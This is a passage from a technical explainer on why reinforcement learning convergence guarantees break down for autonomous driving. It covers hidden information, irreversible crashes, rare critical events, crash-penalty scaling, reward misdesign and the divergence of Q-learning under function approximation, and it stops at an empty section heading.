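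Given the payoffs in the merging example and a crash penalty of −1,000, keeping speed is worthwhile if the crash risk is below about one in 880. A policy trained on the random data will slow down, but one trained on the human data will keep its speed at every van and crash on one pass in 200, because it copied the drivers' speed without access to what they had seen.

Kara and Yüksel's theorem also covers grids, since a grid cell doesn't give the exact position of anything inside it. If costs and transitions vary smoothly enough, acting on the grid's values loses at most an amount proportional to the width of the widest cell. But halving every width in 24 dimensions multiplies the number of cells by about 17 million.

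Another response is to use a method that doesn't need the Markov property. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) points out that other road users' behaviour need not be Markovian, and turns to policy gradients. These methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely if high returns followed them. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and of the surroundings' responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms contain the parameters, so the other terms drop out on differentiation, however much of the past they depend on. The method therefore finds the right direction of improvement on average. It isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, because it can stop at one that is only better than similar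 policies.

### Road users who adapt

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. Other drivers may change these probabilities by adapting to the car, for example by cutting in more often once they notice that it always brakes. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe more generally how, when several learners adapt to each other, the environment seems to change for each of them, and the same policy can bring different rewards from one month to the next.

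The shrinking step sizes that the theorem requires make this worse. Suppose a table has averaged the results of a million merges in front of trucks, with a crash rate of 0.5%. Truck drivers then start closing the gap, and the rate rises to 2%. At the original penalty of −100, braking is the better choice once the risk exceeds about 1.1%. But the old merges count as much as the new ones, so the table's average will not pass that threshold until the car has made about 720,000 more merges, some 14,000 of which end in a crash. With a constant step size, the average would respond much faster, but the values would never settle.

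Game theory offers a weaker goal than optimality, an equilibrium in which no learner sees a reason to change. Kara and Yüksel study equilibria in which each learner does the best it can according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of the others. They show that Q-learning can reach such equilibria in some settings, but leave open whether these equilibria exist in general.

### Mistakes that a car cannot undo

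The theorem would not apply even to a small, unchanging world of fully visible states if some of those states had no way out. Singh and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration algorithms rely on this assumption and that most physical systems violate it, because they would break before they had explored enough. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. A car that tries a manoeuvre with a 0.5% crash risk has less than a 1% chance of making 1,000 tries without crashing.

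Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict exploration to policies that preserve a way back. An exploring policy is δ-safe if, when the experiment ends at a random moment, some return policy would bring the system back to its home state with probability at least δ. The return policy has to work despite the learner's uncertainty about the world, so it is not enough that a way home exists if the learner doesn't know whether it is to the left or to the right. They also show that a list of forbidden states would not work, because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the policy repeats it.

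Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace δ-safety with a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first computes a return policy, then chooses the most informative exploration that satisfies the stricter condition. It explored simulated terrain of up to 50 by 100 cells, or 5,000 states.

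Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, keep the guaranteed way back but need less computation. Their algorithm starts from states known to be safe and expands outwards, trying only the state-action pairs that it can already show to be safe. It identifies these pairs using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unvisited points from nearby ones. They tested it on a rover exploring an unknown map, in a setting where the outcome of each action is certain. The outcomes of a car's actions are not certain, and the method again relies on nearby states being alike.

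Both approaches violate the theorem's main condition by design. A car that never skids cannot learn the values of the actions that end a skid. Its policy can be optimal only for the states it was allowed to explore.

Irreversible losses also affect which policy is best. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes ten steps but carries a 1% risk of destruction, while a safe route takes twenty. Per trip, the direct route averages 89 points and the safe one 80. But a robot that always goes direct makes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, and a robot on the safe route overtakes its total after 112 trips. A discounted return favours the safe route if the discount factor per trip is above about 0.92, so part of the problem is optimising reward over only one trip.

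### Resetting the world in a simulator

A simulator that can start in any state removes the problem of irreversibility, because a crash there costs nothing.

Even at a billion samples a second, visiting each of the 10²⁴ states once would take about 32 million years.

Any guarantee also applies only to the simulated road, which matters especially when information is hidden. Someone has to choose how often a pedestrian is behind the simulated van, and Kara and Yüksel's result implies that the learned values depend on that rate. The simulated crossing described above comes from a set of tests with 10 to 50 pedestrians, 40% of whom cross unexpectedly in the densest setting. A policy trained at that rate might brake for every parked van, while one trained at a rate of one in a million might brake for none. More simulation makes the learned values more accurate for the chosen rate, but it cannot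 show whether that rate is right.

### Learning from logged driving

Recorded human driving comes from real roads, and there is a great deal of it. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of this kind without any further driving. How well it can work depends on whether the record contains the situations and actions that a good policy needs. Chen and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

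C* = max d*(s, a) / d_b(s, a)

Here d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, and d_b(s, a) is that pair's share of the logged data. The maximum is over all pairs, and 0/0 counts as 0. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so C* is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the logs match the optimal policy exactly. For a table with S states, the best offline methods need about

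S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples

so the requirement grows in proportion to C*.

Recoveries from bad positions make this coefficient large. Suppose gusts of wind and careless drivers nearby push even a perfect driver towards the barrier, so one in 100,000 of the optimal policy's decisions is to steer back. If that action in that state makes up only one in 100 million logged decisions, C* is at least 1,000. Ten times as much driving of the same kind would leave it at 1,000, because the coefficient compares shares of decisions. If the logs contain no such recovery, C* is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can then be guaranteed to outperform the logged drivers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) adds the qualification "without further assumptions", and an obvious candidate is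 the assumption that similar states behave alike.

The logs don't need these recoveries if the optimal policy never takes the car near the barrier and nothing else can push it there. Evaluating every policy that training might consider, including poor ones, would require logs that cover whatever any of those policies might do. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, calls this stronger condition difficult to satisfy.

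An action that appears rarely in the logs can also look better than it is. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with random noise added to each observed reward. The data contain thousands of trials of the better option and one of the worse. Choosing the option with the higher observed average picks the worse one about 16% of the time, and adding more trials of the better one does not fix this. In driving, the single trial might be one occasion when a car pulled out in front of a truck and happened to avoid a crash.

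The standard remedy is pessimism, which penalizes actions with few trials instead of giving them a bonus, as the optimistic exploration described earlier does. If the accepted chance of error is 10%, the penalty in the two-option example is about 3.0 after one trial and 0.03 after 10,000, so the worse option is almost never chosen. The resulting policy stays close to what the recorded drivers often did, which is sensible in ordinary traffic but gives the car little help in situations those drivers rarely encountered.

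A car's own errors can take it into states it has rarely visited. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Mistakes* that asking experts to label every such state is often prohibitively expensive. Their method runs the policy in closed-loop simulation, finds states connected with its failures, and tests a set of alternative trajectories from each. If one avoids the failure, it becomes a new training example. If none does, the method discards the state as unrecoverable. A few rounds of this raised a middling planner to the best results on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. However, these states were all simulated. Each update also changes which states the policy reaches next, so each round can expose new mistakes.

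## Why are rare crashes hard to learn from?

Simulation can expose a policy to more of its own mistakes, but a reasonably good policy makes serious ones so rarely that they make up a tiny share of its training data. Noise from uneventful driving then obscures most of what the policy could learn from dangerous moments. The reward is a separate problem, because it sets how much a crash counts against arriving sooner. If that trade-off is wrong, even perfect learning produces a policy that crashes too often.

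### Noise from uneventful driving

Deep learning improves a network by following a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would change the average score. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in that direction and repeats. If the estimate is mostly noise, the steps go in largely random directions.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, work out how much noise rarity can add. Let Y be one example's contribution to the gradient for a single parameter. Each example is either critical, such as a moment just before a crash, or normal, and a fraction 10⁻ʳ of them are critical. Liu and Feng call r the rarity. They compare two estimates made from the same n examples:

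all data: (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

critical data only: (1/n) Σ Yᵢ Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is 1 for a critical example and 0 for a normal one. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Normal examples contribute nothing on average: E[Y(1 − B)] = 0.
- The squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the example is critical: E[Y²B] = 10⁻ʳ E[Y²].

Both estimates then have the same expected value, but the variance of the one that uses all the data is at least 10ʳ times as large. For a single example, the critical-only variance is 10⁻ʳ E[Y²] − E[Y]². This is at most 10⁻ʳ (E[Y²] − E[Y]²), which is 10⁻ʳ times the variance with all the data.

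Suppose r = 6, so that one example in a million is critical, and that every critical example contributes +1 while every normal one contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. The normal contributions cancel on average, which leaves a true gradient of one millionth. When all the data is used, the typical error after n examples is 1/√n, so it takes 10¹² examples to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. At ten examples a second, that is about 3,200 years of driving. Replacing the normal contributions with zeros reduces the number needed to a million examples, or 28 hours of driving. But a million examples include only one critical example on average, so discarding normal data removes noise without adding critical examples to learn from.

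The factor of a million depends heavily on the second assumption. If each normal example contributed exactly zero, instead of the contributions cancelling out, there would be no noise to remove and the two estimates would be identical. If each critical example in the calculation above contributed 100 instead of 1, the ratio of the variances would fall from a million to about 100. Liu and Feng defend the assumption mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's parameters are still random. They add that neither assumption has to hold exactly for the variance to rise steeply as critical examples become rarer.

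A rarity of 6 is plausible for driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), a preprint of the same article, puts the crash probability in the United States at about 1.9 in a million per mile. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour and making ten decisions a second makes 600 decisions per mile. If only one decision per crash counted as critical, r would be about 8.5, but including decisions from the seconds before the crash would lower it. Perception has a similar imbalance. According to Liu and Feng, common objects often outnumber rare, safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

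The difficulty also grows as the policy improves. If a policy gets into danger a tenth as often, its rarity rises by one and the theorem's factor becomes ten times larger.

### How large the crash penalty has to be

An obvious response is to penalise each crash more heavily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues examine how large the penalty must be for an overtaking manoeuvre. A drive that ends in a crash scores −M, and every other drive scores between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes. If crashes have probability p, they lower the average score by pM. When M is much smaller than 1/p, this loss is negligible beside the gains from overtaking more often, and training may produce a reckless policy. To discourage crashes at probability p, M must therefore be well above 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target crash probability of 10⁻⁹, which requires M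 to exceed a billion.

The merging example gives the same scale. With a penalty of M, pulling out in front of the truck is worth 1 − p(1 + M), against −0.14 for braking. The two are equal when

M = 1.14/p − 1

so a car that should refuse any merge with a crash risk above one in a million needs a penalty of about 1.14 million. Its reward for a decision at traffic speed is 0.1.

Such penalties make the returns extremely noisy. The mean square of the score is at least pM², and its average is no further from zero than pM + (1 − p), so

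Var(return) ≥ pM² − (pM + 1 − p)² ≈ pM²

With p = 10⁻⁹ and M = 10¹⁰, the variance is about 10¹¹ and the standard deviation about 320,000, although the scores of ordinary drives differ by at most 2. It would take at least ten trillion drives to tell whether a change in the policy raises the average score by 0.1.

This bound is on the variance of the return, but policy gradient methods multiply the return by a term that depends on the actions taken, so the noise generally passes into the gradient. Engineers usually reduce this noise by subtracting a typical return, called a baseline, from each return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that estimating the baseline would face the same problem, because the estimate relies on the same noisy returns.

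A larger penalty adds noise that makes it harder for the policy to learn everything else, such as speed and comfort. It does not make the information about crashes noisier relative to its size, because the effect on the average (pM) and the resulting noise (√p × M) both grow in proportion to M. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which tested a simulation-trained network on data from a left turn at an unsigned junction in California, reports that larger penalties can harm learning by producing larger gradients, which limits how high the penalty can go.

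Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a learner needs about 1/p drives on average before it has its first crash, and no choice of penalty changes that number.

### Optimal for the reward as written

Even with unlimited data, training would maximise the reward as written. That reward can make a small crash risk worth taking to save time, as in the merging example.

Small details of a reward can also have unintended effects. Suppose a car is stuck behind a queue and receives a reward of −0.5 at every decision. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting indefinitely has a value of −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. If a crash gives a reward of −3 and ends the episode, the optimal policy is to crash. Discounting weakens even an adequate penalty. For a car that decides twice a second, a crash five seconds away is ten decisions ahead, so a penalty of −100 is discounted to about −35.

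In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked for errors of this sort in published work. They collected papers on reinforcement learning for driving from leading venues, wrote out each reward function in a standard format and applied eight sanity checks wherever a paper gave enough detail. One check is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would, with a crash below standing still and standing still below a successful trip. Another uses the reward to calculate the crash probability at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put, which can be converted into a distance per crash and compared with human driving. They also checked for loopholes and for rewards that designers had adjusted by trial and error. They found flaws in nearly all the reward functions. They did not examine the cars' behaviour, so a flawed reward does not prove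 that the trained policy crashed more often, but it does mean that better optimisation would not have been enough to make the policy safe.

### Limits instead of penalties

A designer can also limit crashes directly, much as Li and colleagues limit their safety cost:

maximise the expected return, subject to P(crash) ≤ d

The usual training method turns this back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself. It maximises

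expected return − λ (P(crash) − d)

and raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy stays below. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a method of this type, called Lagrangian, as a baseline and describes it as widely used.

A limit is more explicit than a penalty, but it does not remove the statistical difficulty. In the merging example, refusing every risk above one in a million still requires a λ of about a million. Training must also determine whether the policy is within the limit. Suppose d is one in a million and the true crash probability is ten times that. A batch of 10,000 simulated merges will contain no crash about 90% of the time, and after each such batch the method lowers λ even though the policy's crash probability is ten times the limit. When a crash does occur, λ jumps. The adjustments average out correctly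 over many batches, but very slowly.

An overall limit can also hide concentrated risk. If motorcycles appear in one merge out of 2,000, a policy that always crashes beside a motorcycle and never crashes otherwise still meets a limit of one crash in 1,000 merges. *Safe Autonomous Driving with Latent Dynamics and State-Wise Constraints* addresses this by applying the constraint in each state. Its policies were trained in two simulated towns and evaluated in four others, on 50 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in each. The versions with state-wise constraints scored higher on safety than the baselines that limited expected cost. These results are useful evidence about common errors, but the routes total only about 300 kilometres for each policy, far too little to provide evidence about crashes that happen once in half a million miles.

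Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove safety from the learning problem. Their learned policy chooses only "desires": a target speed, a position in or between lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A planner that uses no learning then searches for the trajectory that best fits these desires, subject to hard constraints such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other vehicles. Since the planner is responsible for preventing crashes, the reward no longer needs a penalty in the billions. They also split each decision into smaller ones, some of which can be judged over 20 or 30 steps of driving instead of about 250, and this further reduces the noise. They demonstrated the system on traffic merging from both sides, using proprietary software, and call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The safety guarantee depends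 on how accurately the system predicts what other vehicles will do.

### Learning only from the critical states

Liu and Feng's theorem suggests discarding the uncritical data as another remedy. Dense reinforcement learning does this by removing the uncritical states from each drive and joining the critical ones together, so that information about a crash passes back through fewer steps. Its developers introduced the deep-network version in 2023 for the background traffic used to test automated cars, not for the cars' own driving policies.

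A later version, which stores its values in a table, has a convergence proof. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses it to learn the probability that a tested car will crash, given the present state and the next action of the surrounding vehicles. The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and every table entry starts at 0. Each run begins in a random critical state, and the algorithm updates only the entries for critical states.

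Yang and colleagues prove that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 even though training visits only the critical state-action pairs infinitely often. No crash can follow from an uncritical state, so its correct value is 0, which is also its initial value in the table. The rest of the argument follows the proof for Q-learning. The theorem still requires finitely many states and actions, and the states treated as critical must include every state that is actually critical.

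That last condition is hard to guarantee, because nobody knows in advance where an unfamiliar car will crash. Yang and colleagues identify critical states using surrogate models, which are simple driving models that stand in for the car. If all the surrogates can handle a situation that the real car cannot, the entry for that situation stays at 0 permanently, and the table lists a dangerous state as perfectly safe. In a related failure in their own simulations, testing in an environment built around one overly cautious surrogate did not arrive at the tested car's true crash rate. They recommend using several surrogates with different driving styles, which makes missing a dangerous state less likely but cannot rule it out.

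The proof does not transfer easily to learning how to drive. An estimate of crash probability can start out correct in most states because the true value there is 0. The value of ordinary driving depends on speed, comfort and progress, so it is neither 0 nor known beforehand. Discarding uneventful data would therefore remove what the policy needs to learn to drive smoothly, and Liu and Feng's first assumption would fail. A system could instead learn ordinary driving from ordinary data and crash risk from critical data, but the theorem covers only learning crash risk.

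The method also does not make a large table small. Yang and colleagues' overtaking scenario has a state of five numbers, whereas the earlier six-vehicle example has 10²⁴ possible states. If one in a million of those were critical, 10¹⁸ would remain. Visiting each once at a billion samples a second would take about 32 years, compared with 32 million years for the full table, and the theorem requires infinitely many visits to each state.

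### Training on near misses

A training set can also include more dangerous cases from the start. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, reward simulated background vehicles for nearly hitting the car under training. The car and the background vehicles learn together, so the situations become harder as the car improves. The reward changes gradually with the danger, whether or not the vehicles collide, so it carries more information than a score that records only collisions. Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology report a similar method, GA2AD, in which background vehicles learn to challenge a driving model with sudden cut-ins and emergency braking.

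A University of Michigan study published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 combined near misses with crashes in training. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Henry Liu, the co-author of the rarity theorem, says the study was motivated by the "seesaw problem", in which engineers retrain a policy to fix one failure and later find another side of the same problem or a new one. Crashes alone show the network what went wrong, while near misses also show it a car getting out of trouble. Liu says that near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. If they were equally informative, adding them would lower the rarity from 6 to about 3, and the factor in the theorem from a million to about a thousand.

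The researchers generated these situations in simulation, gave them priority in training, and tested the result at Mcity, the university's closed test track. The university reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, but its account does not define safety performance or name the policy used for comparison. A photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%", which would make it the best result rather than the typical one. *Self-driving cars*, a shorter account by the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, one of the study's funders, repeats the 90% without a baseline. If the figure means that the car crashes a tenth as often, a policy that used to crash in 3 of every 1,000 merges would now crash in 3 of every 10,000. At that rate, a commuter who merges twice each working day could still expect a collision about every seven years.

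All these methods depend on a person or a model producing the right dangerous situations. Liu and Feng also consider learning systems that would need fewer of them, and note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. A learner driver who has braked for one child running out from behind a van does not need a separate lesson for every van, whereas a table with a separate entry for each situation has to be trained on each one.

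## What changes when a function replaces the table of values?

When a function with adjustable parameters replaces the table, training on one parked van can also improve the values for the next, because the same parameters determine the values in every state. If the function suits the problem, training no longer has to visit every state endlessly. But the proof that training converges with a table no longer applies, and researchers have so far recovered only parts of it.

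### One lesson for many states

The simplest such function is linear:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The features φ are numbers that describe the situation, such as the gap to the truck, and training sets the parameters θ. The earlier table for six vehicles divides each of 24 numbers into ten levels, so it needs 5 × 10²⁴ entries to cover five actions. A linear function of the same 24 numbers and a constant needs 25 parameters for each action, or 125 in total.

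After each decision, Q-learning moves the parameters in proportion to the features:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] φ(s, a)

Learning from one merge therefore changes the estimates for other merges too. If the value of pulling out rises in a straight line with the gap, merges at 10 and 50 metres also determine the value at 30 metres, even if the car has never tried a gap of that size. But if the value drops suddenly below 12 metres, a straight line cannot represent the drop, however many merges the car makes.

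With a function, the data must determine every parameter instead of every table entry. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) uses λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix φφᵀ averaged over the data, to measure how well the data determine the least certain combination of parameters. For a table, λ_min equals μ_min, the minimum occupancy in the bound on how much data ordinary Q-learning needs. With shared features, λ_min can be far larger, so training can need far less data.

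### How fitting a function undoes the contraction

The proof for tables depends on the Bellman operation being a contraction, which shrinks the largest error in every round. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, show that an iterative algorithm converges at a known rate if its average update is a contraction under any measure of distance and the noise is well behaved.

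When a function replaces the table, each round has an extra step, called a projection. The Bellman operation usually produces values that the function cannot represent, so the algorithm replaces them with the closest values the function can represent. "Closest" means having the smallest squared error, weighted by how often each state appears in the data. A projection never increases that weighted error, but it can increase the largest error by more than the Bellman operation reduced it.

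Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives an example with two states and no choices to make. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The discount factor is 0.99, and the function has one parameter and one feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2:

V(1) = θ, V(2) = 2θ

Setting θ = 0 gives the correct values. Suppose training starts at θ = 1, so the estimates are 1 and 2. Both states lead to state 2, so the Bellman operation gives both a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and the largest error falls from 2 to 1.98. Now suppose 99% of the data come from state 1. The best fit to these targets is θ ≈ 1.94, because it nearly matches the target in state 1. But it raises the estimate for state 2 to about 3.88, so the largest error nearly doubles.

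The step-by-step update behaves in the same way. A visit to state 1 pushes θ up by α(1.98θ − θ) = 0.98αθ. A visit to state 2 pushes it down by only 2α(2θ − 1.98θ) = 0.04αθ. On average the update is

θ ← θ − αAθ

with A = 0.99 × (−0.98) + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ −0.97

A negative A makes the parameter θ grow without limit. If the process runs on its own, it soon reaches state 2 and stays there, so its long-run weights are 0 and 1. Then A = +0.04, and θ shrinks to the correct value of zero. The table shows the average result when θ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1.

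| Share of data from state 1 | A | θ after 100 updates | θ after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 50% | −0.47 | 99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 99% | −0.97 | 10,500 | about 10⁴⁰ |

The parameter diverges when state 1 supplies more than about 4% of the data, and collecting more data in the same proportions only makes it diverge further. This matters for driving because several remedies for rare events deliberately change these proportions. Resetting a simulator to critical states and discarding uneventful driving both give some states a larger share of the data than they would have if the policy were driving.

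### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this failure in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a version with six states, in which five lead to the sixth and the sixth leads to itself. All rewards are again zero. Each state's value combines its own parameter with one shared by all the states, and training samples every transition equally often. Suppose the sixth state's estimate is 10 and the others are 1. With γ = 0.99, each of the five outer states has a target of 9.9, which is 8.9 above its estimate, while the sixth state's target is 0.1 below its estimate. The shared parameter therefore gets five large increases for every small decrease. Each round of updates raises the sixth state's estimate, which raises the targets again.

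Q-learning can diverge even when the function has enough parameters to represent everything that a table can. Baird's example of this has seven states and two actions, and Chen, Clarke and Maguluri point out that it uses 14 independent features, one for each state-action pair.

Divergence of this kind needs three ingredients, which the textbook authors Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad":

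- **Function approximation.** With an ordinary table there is nothing to project, and the original proof holds.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the program waits for the full return, the task becomes ordinary regression.
- **Off-policy data.** If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the projection and the Bellman operation shrink the same weighted error.

Q-learning with a neural network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Each is hard to give up, because a table of values would be too large for driving, full returns are noisy, and on-policy learning cannot freely reuse old data or data from human drivers.

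### What converges when the data match the policy

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that the estimate converges when a linear function is used to learn the value of one fixed policy from that policy's own data. Kang summarizes the argument. In the long run, the states the policy enters have the same distribution as the states it leaves. Averaging over next states therefore cannot increase the weighted squared error, discounting shrinks it, and the projection does not increase it, so the combined step is again a contraction.

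The features may be unable to represent the true value function, so the limit usually differs from it. According to the economics survey, the weighted error at the limit is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100. Methods that include more real rewards before bootstrapping reduce the factor to about 11 in one common setting, and to 1 without any bootstrapping.

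The weighting matters for safety because a small average error can hide a large error in rare states, such as those with a motorcycle behind the truck. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 100, the whole crash penalty in the merging example, in one in a million of the states the policy visits, and exact in the rest. The mean squared error is then 100² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01, and the root-mean-square error is only 0.1.

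The theorem also applies only to evaluating a fixed policy. When a program changes its policy to improve it, the values it has to estimate also change.

### Q-learning that stays bounded

For a long time, researchers widely believed that Q-learning with a linear function could diverge however the program explored. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that its parameters stay within a fixed limit under a suitable exploration rule. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, use the same kind of rule. With a small probability ε, the program picks an action at random. Otherwise it picks action a with a probability proportional to

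exp( κ Q(s, a) / ‖θ‖ )

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and κ is a large constant. (If ‖θ‖ is below 1, the rule leaves out the division.) Because of the division, doubling a large set of parameters leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, finds that among the exploration rules he considers that favour good actions, only this type is smooth enough for his analysis.

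Such a program nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The Q-learning target is calculated as if the program always did, so the data are almost on-policy. The guarantee therefore holds only if ε is small enough, whereas the theorem for tables allows any amount of exploration.

Liu and colleagues add a rate, proving that the expected squared size of the parameters falls towards a fixed bound at a speed that depends on the step sizes. They change nothing else in the algorithm and do not assume that the features suit the problem. They prove that a similar exploration rule leads to the optimal values for a table, but for a linear function they prove only that the parameters end up in a bounded region. The size of that region depends on the discount factor, the rewards, the features and the numbers of states and actions.

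Parameters that stay bounded can still settle on a bad answer or never settle. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, construct a problem with two states, two actions and two features, where one of the features is the exact optimal value function. The correct answer is to give that feature a weight of 1 and the other 0, but under the recommended exploration rule the algorithm can also settle close to the opposite weights.

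They ran it 500 times from the same start, chosen so that about half the runs would end at each point. From the first state, the optimal policy has a total discounted cost of 2.92, compared with 6.56 for the policy at the wrong point. The parameters look equally settled in both cases, so a flat training curve cannot show which policy the program has found.

Mehta and Meyn prove that the algorithm converges to one of a finite number of points when it has a single parameter. With two parameters, they cannot rule out that it circles forever, and with more its behaviour could be more complicated. No single exploration rule works best in every case. In the example with two resting points, purely random exploration removes the wrong one. In another example, with one parameter, a fixed random policy can leave the algorithm with no solution, or with two solutions and some starting points from which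 it diverges. Mehta and Meyn advise training several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs and keeping the best.

### Target networks and truncation

Engineers usually stabilise deep Q-learning with a target network, a frozen copy of the parameters that supplies the targets. Training fits the live parameters to these targets for a while, then refreshes the copy and repeats. The targets stay fixed between refreshes, so each stage is ordinary regression.

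This cures Baird's example, because 14 features for 14 pairs leave nothing for the projection to distort. It does not help in general. In Kang's two-state example, complete fitting between refreshes is exactly the calculation that took θ from 1 to 1.94, and each further refresh multiplies it by 1.94 again. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri show the same failure in a problem with two states, two actions and a single feature. With a positive starting value, each refresh changes the parameter to

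θ ← 1 + 1.2γθ

which grows forever if γ is above 5/6.

They add truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the algorithm cuts any larger estimate down to that limit before using it in a target. (It also cuts off estimates below the negative of that limit.) They prove that after T refreshes the expected largest error is at most

γᵀ × (initial error) + (sampling error) + ε_approx / (1 − γ)

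More data and smaller steps can make the sampling error as small as desired, but the last term, which contains ε_approx, remains. ε_approx is the largest error that the projection can introduce when it fits the result of one Bellman round, starting from any values that the function can represent within the limit. For a table, ε_approx is zero and the algorithm converges to the optimal values. The theorem also requires a behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state, although the amount of data needed depends on λ_min rather than on the rarest state-action pair.

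The last term can make the bound too large to be useful. At γ = 0.99, the true values lie between 0 and 100, and an ε_approx of 1 makes the bound at least 100. The bound then guarantees no better accuracy than estimating zero for every state.

The two-state example shows that estimates can stabilize without being accurate. When estimates are capped at 100, θ stops growing at about 97. The estimates for the two states settle at about 97 and 100, although both true values are zero.

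*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several off-policy algorithms, including linear Q-learning, converge when they combine a target network with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty also changes the solution they converge to.

### When the right function is not enough

Even when the features are good enough for a linear function with d parameters to represent the optimal values exactly, a reinforcement learning program may need exponentially many samples to learn to act well. In ordinary regression without noise, d well-chosen observations of those values would determine all the parameters, but the reinforcement learning program observes only rewards and next states.

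Gellért Weisz and colleagues proved this in 2020, even for a program with a simulator that can start in any state. Their hard problems rely on differences between actions that are exponentially small, which left open whether problems with clearly better actions are easier. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that without such a simulator they are not. For any algorithm there is a problem in which the best action beats the next best by a fixed margin in every state, and the algorithm still needs at least

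2^(c × min(d, H)) samples

to come within 0.05 of the optimal return with reasonable probability. H is the number of decisions in an episode and c is a constant.

Their construction hides one special action among a very large number. The features are the same whichever action is special, so a program can identify it only by trying it or by reaching the last decision. Each ordinary action ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half, so with 30 decisions, the chance of reaching the last one is at most about one in 500 million. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derives the same kind of exponential bound from a general measure of how hard a decision problem is to learn.

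These bounds are worst cases, and their construction requires the number of actions to grow exponentially with d, so it does not cover a policy that chooses among five manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues also note that a manageable number of samples is enough if the best action has a clear margin over the others and the simulator can start from any state. The bounds therefore do not show that driving is exponentially hard, but they do rule out the argument that a network large enough to represent good driving must be able to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

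Bellman completeness is a stronger condition that does help. It requires the Bellman operation to turn every function in the class into another function in the class, so that the projection changes nothing. Kang's example fails this test even though the class contains the true values, because the Bellman operation turns (θ, 2θ) into (1.98θ, 1.98θ), which is outside the class unless θ is zero. A class of functions that assign both states the same value would pass. The transition probabilities for real driving are unknown, so nobody can check the condition directly.

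### What policy gradients guarantee instead

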